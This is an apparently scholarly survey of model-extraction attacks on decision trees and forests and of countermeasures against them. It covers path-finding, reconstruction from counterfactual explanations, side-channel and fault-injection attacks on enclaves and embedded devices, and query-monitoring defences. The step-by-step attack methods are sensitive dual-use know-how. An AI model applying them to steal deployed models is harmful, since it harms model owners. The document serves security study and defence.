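Suppose leaves A and E of the example tree predict "approve" and leaves B, C and D predict "reject". A line search can then miss leaf D because the interface returns the same reply at both ends of the line, as in the earlier collision between A and E.

The region where a tree predicts one class is a union of boxes and can have almost any shape. Here the approved region consists of two separate pieces, and a line can leave one and later enter the other. In a large tree, the label can change many times along one line, so equal labels at its ends don't rule out changes in between.

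Basic path-finding explores one leaf per identifier, so on a two-class tree it stops after at most two leaves. An attacker could instead try every input at the chosen precision, but that takes 10,201 queries for the example's two features and about a million for three. For some trees, no method needs far fewer queries.

### A tree with one secret combination

A tree on n yes/no features can return 1 for a single secret combination of values and 0 for every other combination. For n = 3 and the secret 1, 0, 1, it looks like this:

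```
x₁ = 1?
├─ no:  leaf 1, label 0
└─ yes: x₂ = 0?
        ├─ no:  leaf 2, label 0
        └─ yes: x₃ = 1?
                ├─ no:  leaf 3, label 0
                └─ yes: leaf 4, label 1
```

Each of the n nodes sends inputs with the wrong value to its own leaf, and only the secret combination passes every node, so the tree has n + 1 leaves.

With leaf identifiers, path-finding changes each of the n features once from each of the n + 1 leaves, which takes n(n + 1) queries. With labels alone, every wrong combination returns 0, whether one value is wrong or all of them are, so each 0 rules out only the combination just tried. In the worst case, the attacker tries 2ⁿ − 1 combinations and identifies the last one by elimination.

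| Features | Leaves | Feature tests with leaf identifiers | Worst case with labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 110 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 21 | 420 | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 31 | 930 | 1,073,741,823 |

Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help, because every reply is 0 until the attacker hits the secret. Every strategy is therefore equivalent to working through a list, and on average the attacker finds the secret about halfway through. At half a second per query, BigML's speed in 2016, 420 queries take three and a half minutes. The worst case takes six days for 20 features and 17 years for 30.

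Path-finding with labels alone would stop much sooner. Starting from a random combination of 20 values, it would almost certainly receive 0 for that input and for all 20 changes to it, so it would stop after 21 queries with a copy that always returns 0. This copy is wrong on one input in 1,048,576, so its fidelity on uniformly random inputs is about 99.9999%. But if the secret is a valid discount code and most customers enter it correctly, the copy is wrong for most customers.

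Learning theory distinguishes exact learning, which requires a functionally equivalent copy, from approximate learning, which allows the copy to be wrong on a small share η of inputs. The guarantee for approximate learning holds only for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

### Approximate copies from labels

*Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1993) gave an algorithm for trees with yes/no features and two labels. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) restates its guarantee for an attacker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy is wrong on at most a share η of all possible inputs. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the number of nodes and 1/η, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of each. The guarantee counts every combination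 of feature values equally, so it does not cover the discount-code case.

The algorithm writes the two labels as +1 and −1 and treats the tree as a weighted sum of parities. The parity of a group of features is +1 if an even number of them equal 1, and −1 otherwise. A group's weight is the average, over all inputs, of the label times the group's parity. An attacker can estimate this average from random queries.

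There are 2ⁿ groups, but only a few of them can have a large weight in a small tree. The function that is 1 on a single leaf at depth k and 0 elsewhere is a sum of 2ᵏ parities, each with a weight of plus or minus 1/2ᵏ, so the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. For a tree with m leaves, the absolute values therefore add up to at most m, and at most m/θ groups can have a weight with absolute value θ or more.

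To find the large weights, the algorithm first splits the groups into those that contain feature 1 and those that don't, then splits each part by feature 2, and so on. At every stage, it uses pairs of queries to estimate the total squared weight in each part and discards the parts with too little. The copy predicts the sign of the sum of the remaining parities.

For the secret combination with n = 20, the empty group (a constant) has a weight of about −0.999998, and every other group has a weight of magnitude about 0.000002. Unless η is extremely small, the algorithm keeps only the constant and again produces a copy that always returns 0.

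With enough queries, the same method produces an exact copy. In a tree of depth h, every weight is a multiple of 1/2ʰ, so an attacker whose estimates are precise enough can round each one to the true weight. The number of queries is then polynomial in the number of features and 2ʰ. For a balanced tree, 2ʰ is close to the number of leaves. For the chain of 20 tests, it is about a million, although the tree has only 21 leaves. Tramèr and colleagues therefore say that unique leaf identifiers give an exponential speedup over the best label-only method they knew.

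Lopsided trees occur in practice. The Email Spam tree from the 2016 experiments has 219 leaves and a depth of 29, while a balanced tree with as many leaves would have a depth of 8. For a depth of 29, 2ʰ is about 537 million.

Numeric features cause a further problem. Tramèr and colleagues write that the algorithm does not extend to more general trees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to an extension for features with k values, but it assumes a tree in which every node has k branches. The running example would then need 101 branches at each node and grow from five leaves to 6,201, more than half the number of possible inputs.

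### Exact copies with equivalence queries

*Exact Learning Boolean Functions via the Monotone Theory* (Bshouty, 1995) shows how to learn a tree with yes/no features exactly, in time polynomial in the number of features and the size of the tree. This does not contradict the secret-combination example, because the learner can also make equivalence queries, in which it submits a complete candidate copy and receives either confirmation that the copy is correct or an input on which it is wrong.

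For the secret combination, a learner who submits "always 0" receives the secret as the counterexample, so one equivalence query replaces up to a million label queries.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no prediction service that answers equivalence queries. An attacker can imitate an equivalence query by comparing the candidate with the target on random inputs, but the guarantee is only approximate. A sample of 10,000 inputs would include the 20-feature secret only about one time in a hundred. An attacker who has realistic records can compare the two on those instead, so that the guarantee applies to realistic inputs.

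Bshouty's method returns a formula with three layers of "and" and "or" operations instead of a tree. That is good enough for free predictions.

### When computing time is the obstacle

Some attackers want the copy to be a small tree, which is easier to read. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) shows that finding one can be computationally hard. The learner can query labels and also receives random labelled examples from some distribution. The target is a tree on n yes/no features with s leaves, where s is at most proportional to n. The learner must output a tree with at most s leaves whose error on that distribution is below a fixed constant. A method that did this efficiently in every such case could also be used to solve SAT efficiently. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and most researchers believe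 it has no efficient solution.

The hard cases in the proof come from networks of points and links. Each feature stands for a point, and the function returns 1 only if the input selects exactly the two ends of a link. This is the secret-combination function with one secret per link. The size of its smallest tree depends on the smallest number of points that together touch every link, and finding that number is a well-known hard problem.

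The slow step is searching for a tree of size s that fits the labelled examples, for which the fastest known method takes time exponential in n. The number of examples needed for a fixed error is only proportional to s · log n. More queries would not help, since the result holds even if the learner receives the target written out in full as a decision tree.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if the copy may be larger than the target by any constant factor, such as 2 or 100. They also describe a 1989 algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler that is much faster but can return a tree with as many as n^O(log s) leaves.

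The difficulty here also depends on the input distribution. If all inputs count equally, a query algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan (2022) finds a tree in almost polynomial time. The hardness results are not reliable protection for a model's owner, because they concern the worst case and an attacker can avoid them by accepting a large tree or another kind of model.

### Training a copy on the replies

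An attacker can query the target model for labels and train a new model on them. Tramèr and colleagues describe three ways to choose the queries.

- Uniform retraining uses random inputs.
- Line-search retraining uses bisection to find inputs close to the places where the label changes.
- Adaptive retraining works in rounds. After each round, the attacker trains a copy and queries the inputs about which that copy is least certain.

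For linear two-class models, adaptive retraining needed an average of 827 queries to produce copies that agreed with their targets on over 99% of tested inputs. The 2016 paper tests none of these strategies on trees. In a footnote, the authors write that they expect poor results because tree-training algorithms are greedy.

A greedy algorithm chooses the split that best separates the labels at the current node and never reconsiders it. Suppose the target approves an input if x and y are both at most 50 or both above 50. With evenly spread inputs, every first split leaves each side half approved and half rejected. The algorithm's choice then depends on random variation in the sample, and every later split depends on that choice. The copy may need many extra nodes to compensate for a poor first split, though the target has only four leaves.

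### An active-learning attack on trees

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a retraining attack on trees. They used active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Oliynyk and colleagues note that a human expert normally provides the labels, whereas in an extraction attack they come from the target model.

The attacker first trains a tree on a small random sample, then generates more random inputs and decides whether to query each one. To decide, the attacker compares the current tree with an altered version that gives the new input a different label. If the altered tree fits the earlier replies almost as well, those replies do not determine the label, so the attacker sends the query. If it fits much worse, the attacker sends the query only with some probability p. A reply to such a query has weight 1/p in later error calculations, which corrects for the inputs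 that the attacker skipped.

The attacker always queries when the difference in error between the two trees is at most

√(c · log n / (n − 1)) + c · log n / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs considered so far and c is a constant. With c = 8, which the inventors of the method used for trees, this limit is 0.29 after 1,000 inputs and 0.03 after 100,000. If the altered tree differs only in the label of one leaf, and that leaf covers less than 3% of the inputs, the attacker is still paying for every query there after 100,000 inputs. The method may therefore save little on trees with many small leaves.

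The next table shows the results. The paper reports how often each model matched the true labels, but not how often the copy matched the target. The last column therefore gives the range of agreement that these accuracies allow, assuming both models were tested on the same records. The lower end assumes that the two models never err on the same record.

| Data set | Path-finding queries | Active-learning queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Possible agreement |
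|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% | 61.4–99.0% |
| Steak | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% | 25.2–79.0% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 76.2–97.4% |
| GSS happiness | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% | 58.3–99.7% |

The Steak copy was 21 percentage points more accurate than its target, so it must have disagreed with the target on at least 21% of the test records. This is a strange result for a copy that learned only from the target's labels, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not explain it. They conclude that the attack works without any extra information, using up to about 14 times as many queries as path-finding. The figures support this if the attacker wants an accurate model, but they do not establish high fidelity, let alone functional equivalence.

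The test was also easier than attacking a typical tree, because the researchers had already sorted numeric values into bins and turned the bins into yes/no features. The attack never had to find a threshold on a continuous scale.

The attack on trees used uniformly random inputs and no real records, which made the test strict in one respect. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that many reported extraction successes mainly reflect the attacker's access to suitable data, and recommends testing attackers who have little or none. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the largest of the four attacks would cost about $25.

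### Path-finding with plain labels in 2026

Using only the predicted classes, Sander and colleagues ran path-finding on eight classification trees they had trained on BigML, including the diabetes tree mentioned earlier. The table gives the best copy's agreement with its target on the training data.

| Tree | Features | Leaves | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 9 | 24 | 95% |
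| Parkinsons | 10 | 17 | 407 | 89% |
| Musk | 70 | 116 | 9,386 | 84% |
| Spam | 45 | 207 | 3,305 | 82% |
| Breast Cancer | 13 | 20 | 597 | 81% |
| SPECTF Heart | 21 | 26 | 438 | 73% |
| EEG Eye | 14 | 227 | 3,612 | 64% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 126 | 193 | 54% |

None of the copies was equivalent to its target. All the trees except Iris have two classes, so a copy of any of them could score at least 50% by always predicting the target's more common label. The Diabetes copy scored barely above 50%.

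The two worst copies came from the trees with the most leaves per feature, about 16 each, compared with fewer than five for all the others. When a tree tests the same few features repeatedly, the label is more likely to change along a line and then return to its starting value, so the search misses the changes. The number of leaves alone doesn't explain the differences between the copies, since the copy of the Spam tree did much better than the copy of the smaller Diabetes tree.

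## Replies and leaks that reveal more than the leaf reached

An owner who stops returning confidence scores may still return other information with each label, or may run the tree on hardware that leaks the path taken to reach the label. An attacker can use either in place of the missing leaf identifiers.

### Explanations that point to the nearest border

A counterfactual explanation is an input that is close to the submitted one but receives a different prediction. For example, a bank might tell an applicant rejected at an income of $38,000 that it would have approved the loan at $42,000. This reveals that the prediction changes somewhere between the two incomes. An optimal counterfactual is the nearest input with a different prediction, so it lies right at the boundary between the two predictions.

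Khouna and colleagues use optimal counterfactuals in an exact attack, the Tree Reconstruction Attack. They assume a service that accepts an input and a region of the input space. The service returns the nearest input in that region that gets a different prediction, or reports that there is none.

```
TREE_RECONSTRUCTION:
    queue = [the whole input space]
    while queue is not empty:
        region = next region from queue
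        x  = centre of region
        x′ = nearest input in region with a different prediction
        if x′ exists: split region at x′, add the parts to queue
        else:         record region with the prediction for x
```

Their example has two features that run from 0 to 1. The attacker submits the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and receives (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the attacker splits the square at x₂ = 0.4. The next query, in the upper part, reveals a border at x₁ = 0.7, and the attacker splits that part there.

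The running example shows a complete attack. As before, leaves A and E predict "approve" and leaves B, C and D predict "reject".

| Query | Region: x, y | Centre | Prediction | Nearest different input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100, 0–100 | (50, 50) | reject | (40, 50) | split at x = 40 |
| 2 | 0–40, 0–100 | (20, 50) | approve | (20, 71) | split at y = 70 |
| 3 | 41–100, 0–100 | (70, 50) | approve | (60, 50) | split at x = 60 |
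| 4 | 0–40, 0–70 | (20, 35) | approve | none | record |
| 5 | 0–40, 71–100 | (20, 85) | reject | none | record |
| 6 | 41–60, 0–100 | (50, 50) | reject | none | record |
| 7 | 61–100, 0–100 | (80, 50) | approve | none | record |

After seven queries, the attacker has the correct label for all 10,201 inputs. The copy has four boxes instead of five because C and D both predict "reject" and the threshold between them never affects a label. Path-finding needed 56 queries on this tree, as well as leaf identifiers.

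### Why bisection and identifiers become unnecessary

A line search approximates a threshold by repeated halving, but an optimal counterfactual, the input nearest to x that gets a different prediction, contains the exact value. The inputs with a different prediction form a set of boxes. The nearest point of a box differs from x only on features where x lies outside the box's interval, and there it takes the value at the near end of the interval, which is a threshold of the tree.

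A small inaccuracy can remain. If a real-valued feature must exceed 0.4, there is no smallest permitted value, so the service can only return a point slightly past the border.

The reply "none exists" replaces the leaf identifiers. The provider has searched the whole region, so the attacker no longer has to infer from matching replies that nothing lies between the queried points. In effect, the provider answers an equivalence query about that region.

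Extracting a tree with one secret combination of 20 yes/no features can take over a million queries with labels alone. If the interface returns counterfactuals, the first one for any wrong combination is the secret itself. Confirming the rest of the tree brings the total to at most 41 queries if the attacker splits on one feature at a time.

The attack also works on a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. A forest's reply combines the outputs of leaves in many trees, so path-finding has no single leaf identifier to use. But every tree splits on one feature at a time, so the combined prediction is still constant within boxes. Khouna and colleagues note that a single decision tree, possibly a large one, can represent the same function. Their attack recovers that function without separating the original trees.

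### The worst case

Khouna and colleagues count split levels, which are the distinct thresholds on a feature. Two nodes that both test "x at most 40" share one split level. If feature i has sᵢ split levels, they give the worst-case number of queries as

O(∏ sᵢ),

the product over all features that have at least one split level.

This formula can mislead when there are many features. Twenty yes/no features have one split level each, so the product is 1, but they have 1,048,576 combinations, and a model could give every neighbouring pair a different label. A more precise count appears in the paper's later analysis. Extending every threshold across the whole space produces a grid of ∏(sᵢ + 1) cells. In the worst case, the attacker has to confirm each cell separately. Each split adds one region, so reaching that many regions takes one split fewer than there are cells. The total is

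2 · ∏(sᵢ + 1) − 1

queries. For the example tree, with two thresholds on each feature, this gives 17.

A chessboard pattern needs at least one query per square. For other trees, the extra queries come from splitting in a bad order. Suppose a tree first tests "y at most 60" and, only if the answer is yes, "x at most 55", with a different label at each of its three leaves. From (50, 50), the border at x = 55 is closer, so the attacker splits there first. The threshold on y now runs through both halves, so the attacker has to find it twice. The attack takes seven queries, while splitting on y first would take five.

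The competitive ratio measures this waste. It divides the attack's number of queries by the number needed by someone who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it. For n split levels, Khouna and colleagues put that minimum at 2n + 1, with n queries to show the splits and n + 1 to confirm the regions. The worst-case ratio is therefore

(2 · ∏(sᵢ + 1) − 1) / (2n + 1),

or 7/5 in the example with three leaves. They also prove that no attack that keeps splitting regions in this way can achieve a better worst-case ratio by submitting a corner or a random point instead of the centre.

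The ratio grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features with ten split levels each, it is about 258 million, and the attack could take about 52 billion queries. The paper's worst cases include trees that are a single chain of tests, so a tree with only 101 leaves could require that many queries. Path-finding's bound is polynomial in the number of leaves. With 17 midpoints per threshold, its searches on a tree of that size would take fewer than 174,000 queries. If leaf identifiers are available, path-finding has the better guarantee for trees with many features.

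### How many queries the tests took

Khouna and colleagues report tests on six data sets, although their table lists only five: Adult, COMPAS, Credit Card, German Credit and Student Performance. These have between 5 and 43 features after preparation. The target trees had either a maximum depth between 4 and 10 or no depth limit, and the researchers pruned them to avoid overfitting. They repeated each experiment five times. Path-finding received leaf identifiers and ran with ε = 0.00001.

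The Tree Reconstruction Attack usually recovered the trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. The gap was smaller for large trees on Adult and Student Performance, the data sets with the most features, as one would expect from the worst-case formula.

The fine precision probably put path-finding at some disadvantage. Many of the features take whole-number values, for which ε = 1 is enough. On a feature with a range of 100, using ε = 0.00001 instead raises the midpoints per threshold from 7 to 24. That could explain about a threefold difference, but not a hundredfold one.

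The researchers tested random forests on COMPAS only. Every copy matched its target on all the test inputs.

| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Across the COMPAS forests, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38. A forest with thousands of nodes and few features must repeat many of its tests, and repeated tests add no new borders. COMPAS has only five features, three of them yes/no, so these forests were easy targets for an attack whose query count depends on the grid of thresholds. The results don't show how it would perform on a forest with forty features.

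### What one query asks of the provider

These query counts are not directly comparable with path-finding's, because the provider only runs the tree once per path-finding query but has to solve an optimisation problem for the Tree Reconstruction Attack. The experiments used OCEAN, which finds the nearest counterfactual by mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimising over numbers and yes/no choices subject to constraints. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) warn that a single explanation request can require very different amounts of work on the server. They recommend that studies state whether they count requests or model evaluations.

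Choosing the region is a bigger obstacle. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CUTPURSE* that deployed explanation services rarely let the user confine the search to a chosen box. A service might have good reason to allow limits on some features, such as age, which an applicant cannot change, but the attack needs limits on every feature.

Without them, the attacker loses the confirmation. In query 7 of the example, the nearest rejected input to (80, 50) anywhere in the space is (60, 50), which lies outside the region. This reply proves only that every input less than 20 away from the centre is approved, so the attacker would need more queries to check the top and bottom of the region.

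The attack also needs optimal explanations, meaning that each one gives the nearest input with a different prediction. Many tools use a faster search whose result can lie well past the threshold, and a failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. The attack therefore shows how much an ideal explanation service would reveal, but not that an attacker could copy a tree from an existing service with so few queries.

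### Copies trained on explanations

Other attacks require less and produce only an approximate copy. CF, by Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), trains a new model, called a surrogate, on the submitted inputs and their counterfactuals, each with its label. DualCF, by Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), also requests the counterfactual of each counterfactual. This second counterfactual is back on the original input's side of the decision boundary, so the surrogate learns from inputs on both sides.

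According to Oksuz and colleagues, CF reached about 93% fidelity on the Adult data with 1,000 queries, but its targets were logistic regressions and neural networks. Khouna and colleagues tested CF and DualCF on trees and forests, with a budget of 50 queries per node for single trees. At every budget, the attacks' surrogates had lower fidelity than the Tree Reconstruction Attack's partial copies. On the COMPAS forests, both attacks reached 98–100% fidelity with 3,000 queries, but neither can certify that a copy is exact.

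Both attacks did better when the surrogate was also a tree or forest, but knowing the target's training settings gave no advantage. They usually did better with counterfactuals from DiCE, a heuristic tool, than with optimal ones. Khouna and colleagues suggest that DiCE's replies are more varied and not all close to a border. Ordinary training treats an optimal counterfactual as another labelled example and ignores that no closer counterfactual exists, information that the exact attack uses.

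Some services explain a prediction by listing its most important features. Two common methods are SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the credit for the prediction, and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input. AUTOLYCUS, an attack published in 2024, changes the most important features of known inputs, queries the service with the altered inputs and trains a surrogate on the replies. Oksuz and colleagues report that the surrogate closely matched the target with few queries in favourable cases, but that complex trees required more sample data with greater variety.

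Magara and colleagues tested which part of the explanation helped AUTOLYCUS. Across six data sets and five kinds of target model, choosing features by their importance was no better overall than choosing them at random. LIME also outputs the edges of the bins into which it divides each numeric feature, and using these edges in new queries raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points.

By default, LIME puts these bin edges at the quartiles of its background data, not at the target's thresholds, so an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same values. The researchers' own attack did this without requesting any explanations, though it needed confidence values and some realistic data. Its fidelity on numeric data was 7 points higher than that of AUTOLYCUS with the bin edges. These findings apply to the default settings of LIME and SHAP. They do not weaken the case against optimal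 counterfactuals, which contain the target's actual thresholds.

### What the turns of a path reveal

An attacker with access to the machine that runs the tree may be able to observe the path an input takes. Each test sends the input one of two ways, and the sequence of branches is different for every leaf, so it identifies the leaf even if all the leaves return the same label.

The turns also reveal the order of the nodes. The next table compares the example tree with the equivalent tree that tests "x at most 60" at the root.

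| Leaf | Turns in the example tree | Turns in the equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| B | yes, no | yes, yes, no |
| C | no, yes, yes | yes, no, yes |
| D | no, yes, no | yes, no, no |
| E | no, no | no |

No ordinary reply, even to an incomplete input, could distinguish these two trees. One observed path to E is enough to tell them apart, because that path includes two tests in the example tree and only one in the other.

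### TrEEStealer and protected enclaves

In TrEEStealer, Sander and colleagues extract decision trees by inferring which way the program turns at each test. Their targets run inside trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that encrypt a program's memory and isolate it from the machine's operator, so a model owner can run a tree on a rented server without showing it to the cloud company. The attacker controls the server's operating system or the software that manages its virtual machines, and can also send queries. The attacker infers the turns from the processor's internal records and event counters.

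The attack reconstructs the tree from the root downwards.

1. Send an input with every feature at the top of its range. The observed turns show how many nodes are on its path.
2. Take the highest node that is still unknown and change one feature at a time until the turn at that node changes. The node tests that feature.
3. Bisect along the feature, watching only this node's turn, to find the threshold.
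4. Add any new nodes that these inputs reached, and repeat.

Every query also passes through other nodes, and the attacker uses the branch taken at each one to narrow the possible range of its threshold, which saves queries later.

When a path tests the same feature twice, the attacker must vary that feature without changing the result of the earlier test. In the example, the input (100, 100) passes the root and node 3. Suppose the attacker already knows that the root tests "x at most 40". The attacker sets x to 41, just past that threshold, because setting it to 0 would divert the input at the root and it would never reach node 3. The turn at node 3 changes from "no" to "yes", so node 3 also tests x. Bisection between 41 and 100 finds its threshold at 60, and the attacker now has both tests in the right order.

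For a tree with m leaves and d numeric features with range R, the number of queries grows as

m · d + m · log₂(R/ε),

since each node needs up to d queries to identify its feature and one bisection to find its threshold. On the example tree, that makes at most 37 queries: one to start, then up to two for the feature and seven for the threshold at each of the four nodes.

Sander and colleagues tested the query logic on the same ten trees they attacked with path-finding. TrEEStealer matched every target on 100% of the training records, using between 55 queries for Iris and 20,632 for the CT scan tree. On the appliances tree, the only one path-finding fully copied from plain predictions, TrEEStealer used 4,090 queries, about a seventh of path-finding's 28,088.

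The attack averaged 88 queries for each of the 234 internal nodes in the CT scan tree. The tree has many features, and the attack probably used most of those queries to find the right one.

The attacks were more limited on real hardware. The researchers found leaks in three software libraries, but whether a library leaked depended on how developers had compiled it. On Intel's processors, OpenCV leaked only in debug builds. With mlpack, another of the libraries, the processor's record of recent branches could cover only trees up to eleven nodes deep, and six of the ten test trees are deeper. Sander and colleagues also concede that path-finding may be better where a service returns detailed replies and observing the hardware is expensive.

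### BarkBeetle and induced faults

Wang and colleagues designed BarkBeetle mainly for trees on small embedded devices that the attacker can physically handle. Briefly disturbing the power supply can make the device get a comparison wrong and send the input down the other branch. The attacker needs to know when the device evaluates each node, and Wang and colleagues assume that timing or power measurements reveal this. They also assume the attacker can tell the leaves apart.

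Forcing a turn reveals tests on a path that a line search cannot attribute to it. Suppose the attacker starts at (80, 50), in leaf E of the example tree, and lowers x. The output changes at 60. The attacker then forces the "no" branch at node 3 and keeps lowering x. The output stays E until x reaches 40, where the root sends the input elsewhere. The path to E therefore tests x twice. In the equivalent tree with 60 at the root, forcing the "no" branch at the root would give E for every value of x.

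BarkBeetle works through each path from the bottom up. It first sets one feature at a time to an extreme value to see which features affect the path, then forces individual nodes to find where each feature is tested. When a path tests a feature more than once, BarkBeetle finds the threshold nearest the leaf, forces that node and searches for the next threshold up the path.

In simulation, BarkBeetle needed fewer queries than path-finding on all five trees that Wang and colleagues tested.

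| Tree | Path-finding queries | BarkBeetle queries | Of which with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 169 | 164 | 45 |
| Diabetes Diagnosis | 256 | 248 | 29 |
| Medical Provider Charge | 2,541 | 1,718 | 311 |
| Bitcoin Price | 11,460 | 4,092 | 831 |
| Appliances Energy Prediction | 10,342 | 5,355 | 329 |

These counts assume that every fault works at the first attempt. The researchers also induced real faults on a small circuit board running the diabetes tree, with the board's fault detection switched off. Their results section reports 703 extra runs for the 29 faults, while the introduction gives about 1,900. Even the lower figure brings the total to 951 runs, well above the 256 for path-finding. At about 24 extra runs per fault, the Bitcoin tree would need some 20,000 extra runs. An attacker who owns the device pays no fee per query, so the main benefit of BarkBeetle is the additional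 structure it recovers.

### Ensembles under hardware attacks

Combining many trees hides the output of each one. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to apply BarkBeetle directly to boosted trees because the attacker sees only the sum of the trees' outputs.

An attacker who observes the turns can still recover the features, thresholds and node order of every tree in an ensemble, but not the values at the leaves. Sander and colleagues propose guessing these values and adjusting them until the copy's predictions match the target's, but they have not tested this. A more direct method works if the forest averages numerical predictions. The attacker knows which leaf the input reached in each tree, so every reply gives a linear equation in the leaf values, and enough different replies determine all of the forest's predictions.

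### The attacks compared

In the table, m is the number of leaves, d the number of numeric features, h the depth of the tree, R the range of a feature and sᵢ the number of split levels on feature i. Formulas with a logarithm leave out constant factors.

| Attack | What the attacker must observe or control | What it recovers | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-finding | A unique identifier for each leaf | Every leaf's box and prediction | m² · d · log₂(R/ε) |
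| Tree Reconstruction Attack | The nearest counterfactual in a chosen region, or confirmation that none exists | The exact prediction function of a tree or forest, without the original node order | At most 2 · ∏(sᵢ + 1) − 1; 74–148 on COMPAS forests |
| CF and DualCF | Labels and counterfactuals | An approximate copy | No bound for an exact copy; 98–100% fidelity with 3,000 queries on COMPAS forests |
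| AUTOLYCUS | Labels, feature importance and some sample data | An approximate copy | No bound for an exact copy |
| TrEEStealer | The prediction and every turn on the path | All nodes in order, including repeated features | m · d + m · log₂(R/ε); 55–20,632 on ten trees |
| BarkBeetle | Distinguishable leaves and the timing of each node, with the ability to force a turn | All nodes in order, including repeated features | m · d · (2h + log₂(R/ε)); 164–5,355 on five trees, plus failed faults |

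## Limiting and detecting extraction

Path-finding requires replies that distinguish the leaves and many queries close to the tree's thresholds. An owner can change the reply format so that replies no longer identify leaves. An owner who wants to keep detailed replies can instead watch for suspicious queries or falsify some answers.

### Changing what the interface returns

| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to honest customers |
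|---|---|---|
| Withhold confidence scores | Leaves with the same label look alike, so line searches stop too early | They cannot tell a safe prediction from a doubtful one |
| Round the scores | More leaves share an identifier | They cannot rank similar cases |
| Refuse incomplete inputs | The top-down attack cannot start, but path-finding still works | They must supply every value, even one that the tree would not have tested |
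| Remove the "fields" entry | A top-down attacker has to try features one at a time | They no longer see which features the tree used |

How much rounding reduces the usefulness of the replies depends on how customers use them. A bank that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer may not need confidence scores to five decimal places. Three bands of high, medium and low confidence might be enough, and a two-class tree would then have at most six leaf identifiers. In a regression tree, the prediction itself identifies the leaf, so the prediction would have to be rounded, and Tramèr and colleagues note that this may make the output less useful than rounding confidence scores would.

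An owner can also block the top-down attack by filling in missing values before the tree runs, rather than refusing incomplete inputs. The customer still gets a prediction, although it may depend on a guessed value.

None of these changes stops an attacker who is satisfied with an approximate copy, since labels alone are enough to train one.

Of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed, only PredictionIO returned labels without confidence scores in early 2016. Amazon gave its scores to 16 significant digits. The services also differed in how they handled incomplete inputs, and Amazon's logistic regression treated omitted features as zero. The survey is ten years old and providers can change these settings at any time, so an owner has to check the provider's current documentation to learn what a service returns today.

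### Estimating what a customer could have learned

An owner can also estimate how much of the tree the replies to a customer reveal, whatever attack the customer is using. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues propose two monitors that do this.

The first monitor trains its own decision tree on a customer's queries and the replies, then tests the tree on a validation set, a sample of labelled records from the owner. The test uses entropy, which measures how mixed the labels in a group are. If the classes have shares pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 for a group with a single label and 1 for an even mix of two labels.

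A tree T sorts the validation set S into groups Sₗ, one for each leaf. Its information gain is the resulting drop in entropy:

IG(S, T) = entropy(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) · entropy(Sₗ).

The customer's extraction status is the information gain of the monitor's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree. Suppose the validation set has 50 approvals and 50 rejections, and the owner's tree separates them perfectly, so its gain is 1. The monitor's tree produces two groups of 50, each with 40 records of one label and 10 of the other. Its gain is 0.28, so the status is 28%. But a copy like this would agree with the owner's tree on 80% of the records, so an owner should not read the status as a measure of fidelity.

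The second monitor measures coverage of the input space. For each leaf, it stores the lowest and highest value of every feature among the customer's queries. These values define a box inside the leaf region. If the customer can tell leaves apart, every input in the box must return the same reply, so the customer can predict all of them. The monitor adds up the volumes of these boxes for each class i and calculates

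status = Σ pᵢ · (volume of the customer's boxes in class i) / (total volume of class i),

where pᵢ is the share of training records in class i.

Path-finding fills these boxes quickly. In the earlier trace, the first round searches along x and y from (50, 50) with 22 different queries. The queries in leaf D reach all four sides of its region, so the monitor counts D as fully known. If leaves B, C and D predict "reject", D makes up about 49% of the rejected region. If half of the training records are rejections, the status is already about 25%. The queries in A, C and E add nothing yet because those in each leaf lie on a single line, so their box has no area.

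Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitors on four BigML data sets, with attackers who used either path-finding or random queries. The coverage estimate stayed close to how often the copies actually agreed with the target on test records. The information-gain estimate was too high early in a path-finding attack, because the monitor trained its tree on every reply, while path-finding recorded only the leaves it had finished. The higher estimate is arguably the more useful warning, since the attacker could have trained a tree on the same replies.

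Coverage works only for numeric features, because a categorical feature such as colour has no volume. The tests also simulated only attackers, so they do not show how often an honest customer who needs many predictions would set off an alarm.

### Accounts that work together

An attacker can divide the queries among several accounts. Kesarwani and colleagues use a greedy search to look for the k accounts whose combined queries reveal the most about the model. It starts with the account whose own queries reveal the most and repeatedly adds the account that raises the joint status most. Choosing five of 1,000 accounts this way takes 4,990 comparisons, whereas testing every group of five would take about 8.25 trillion.

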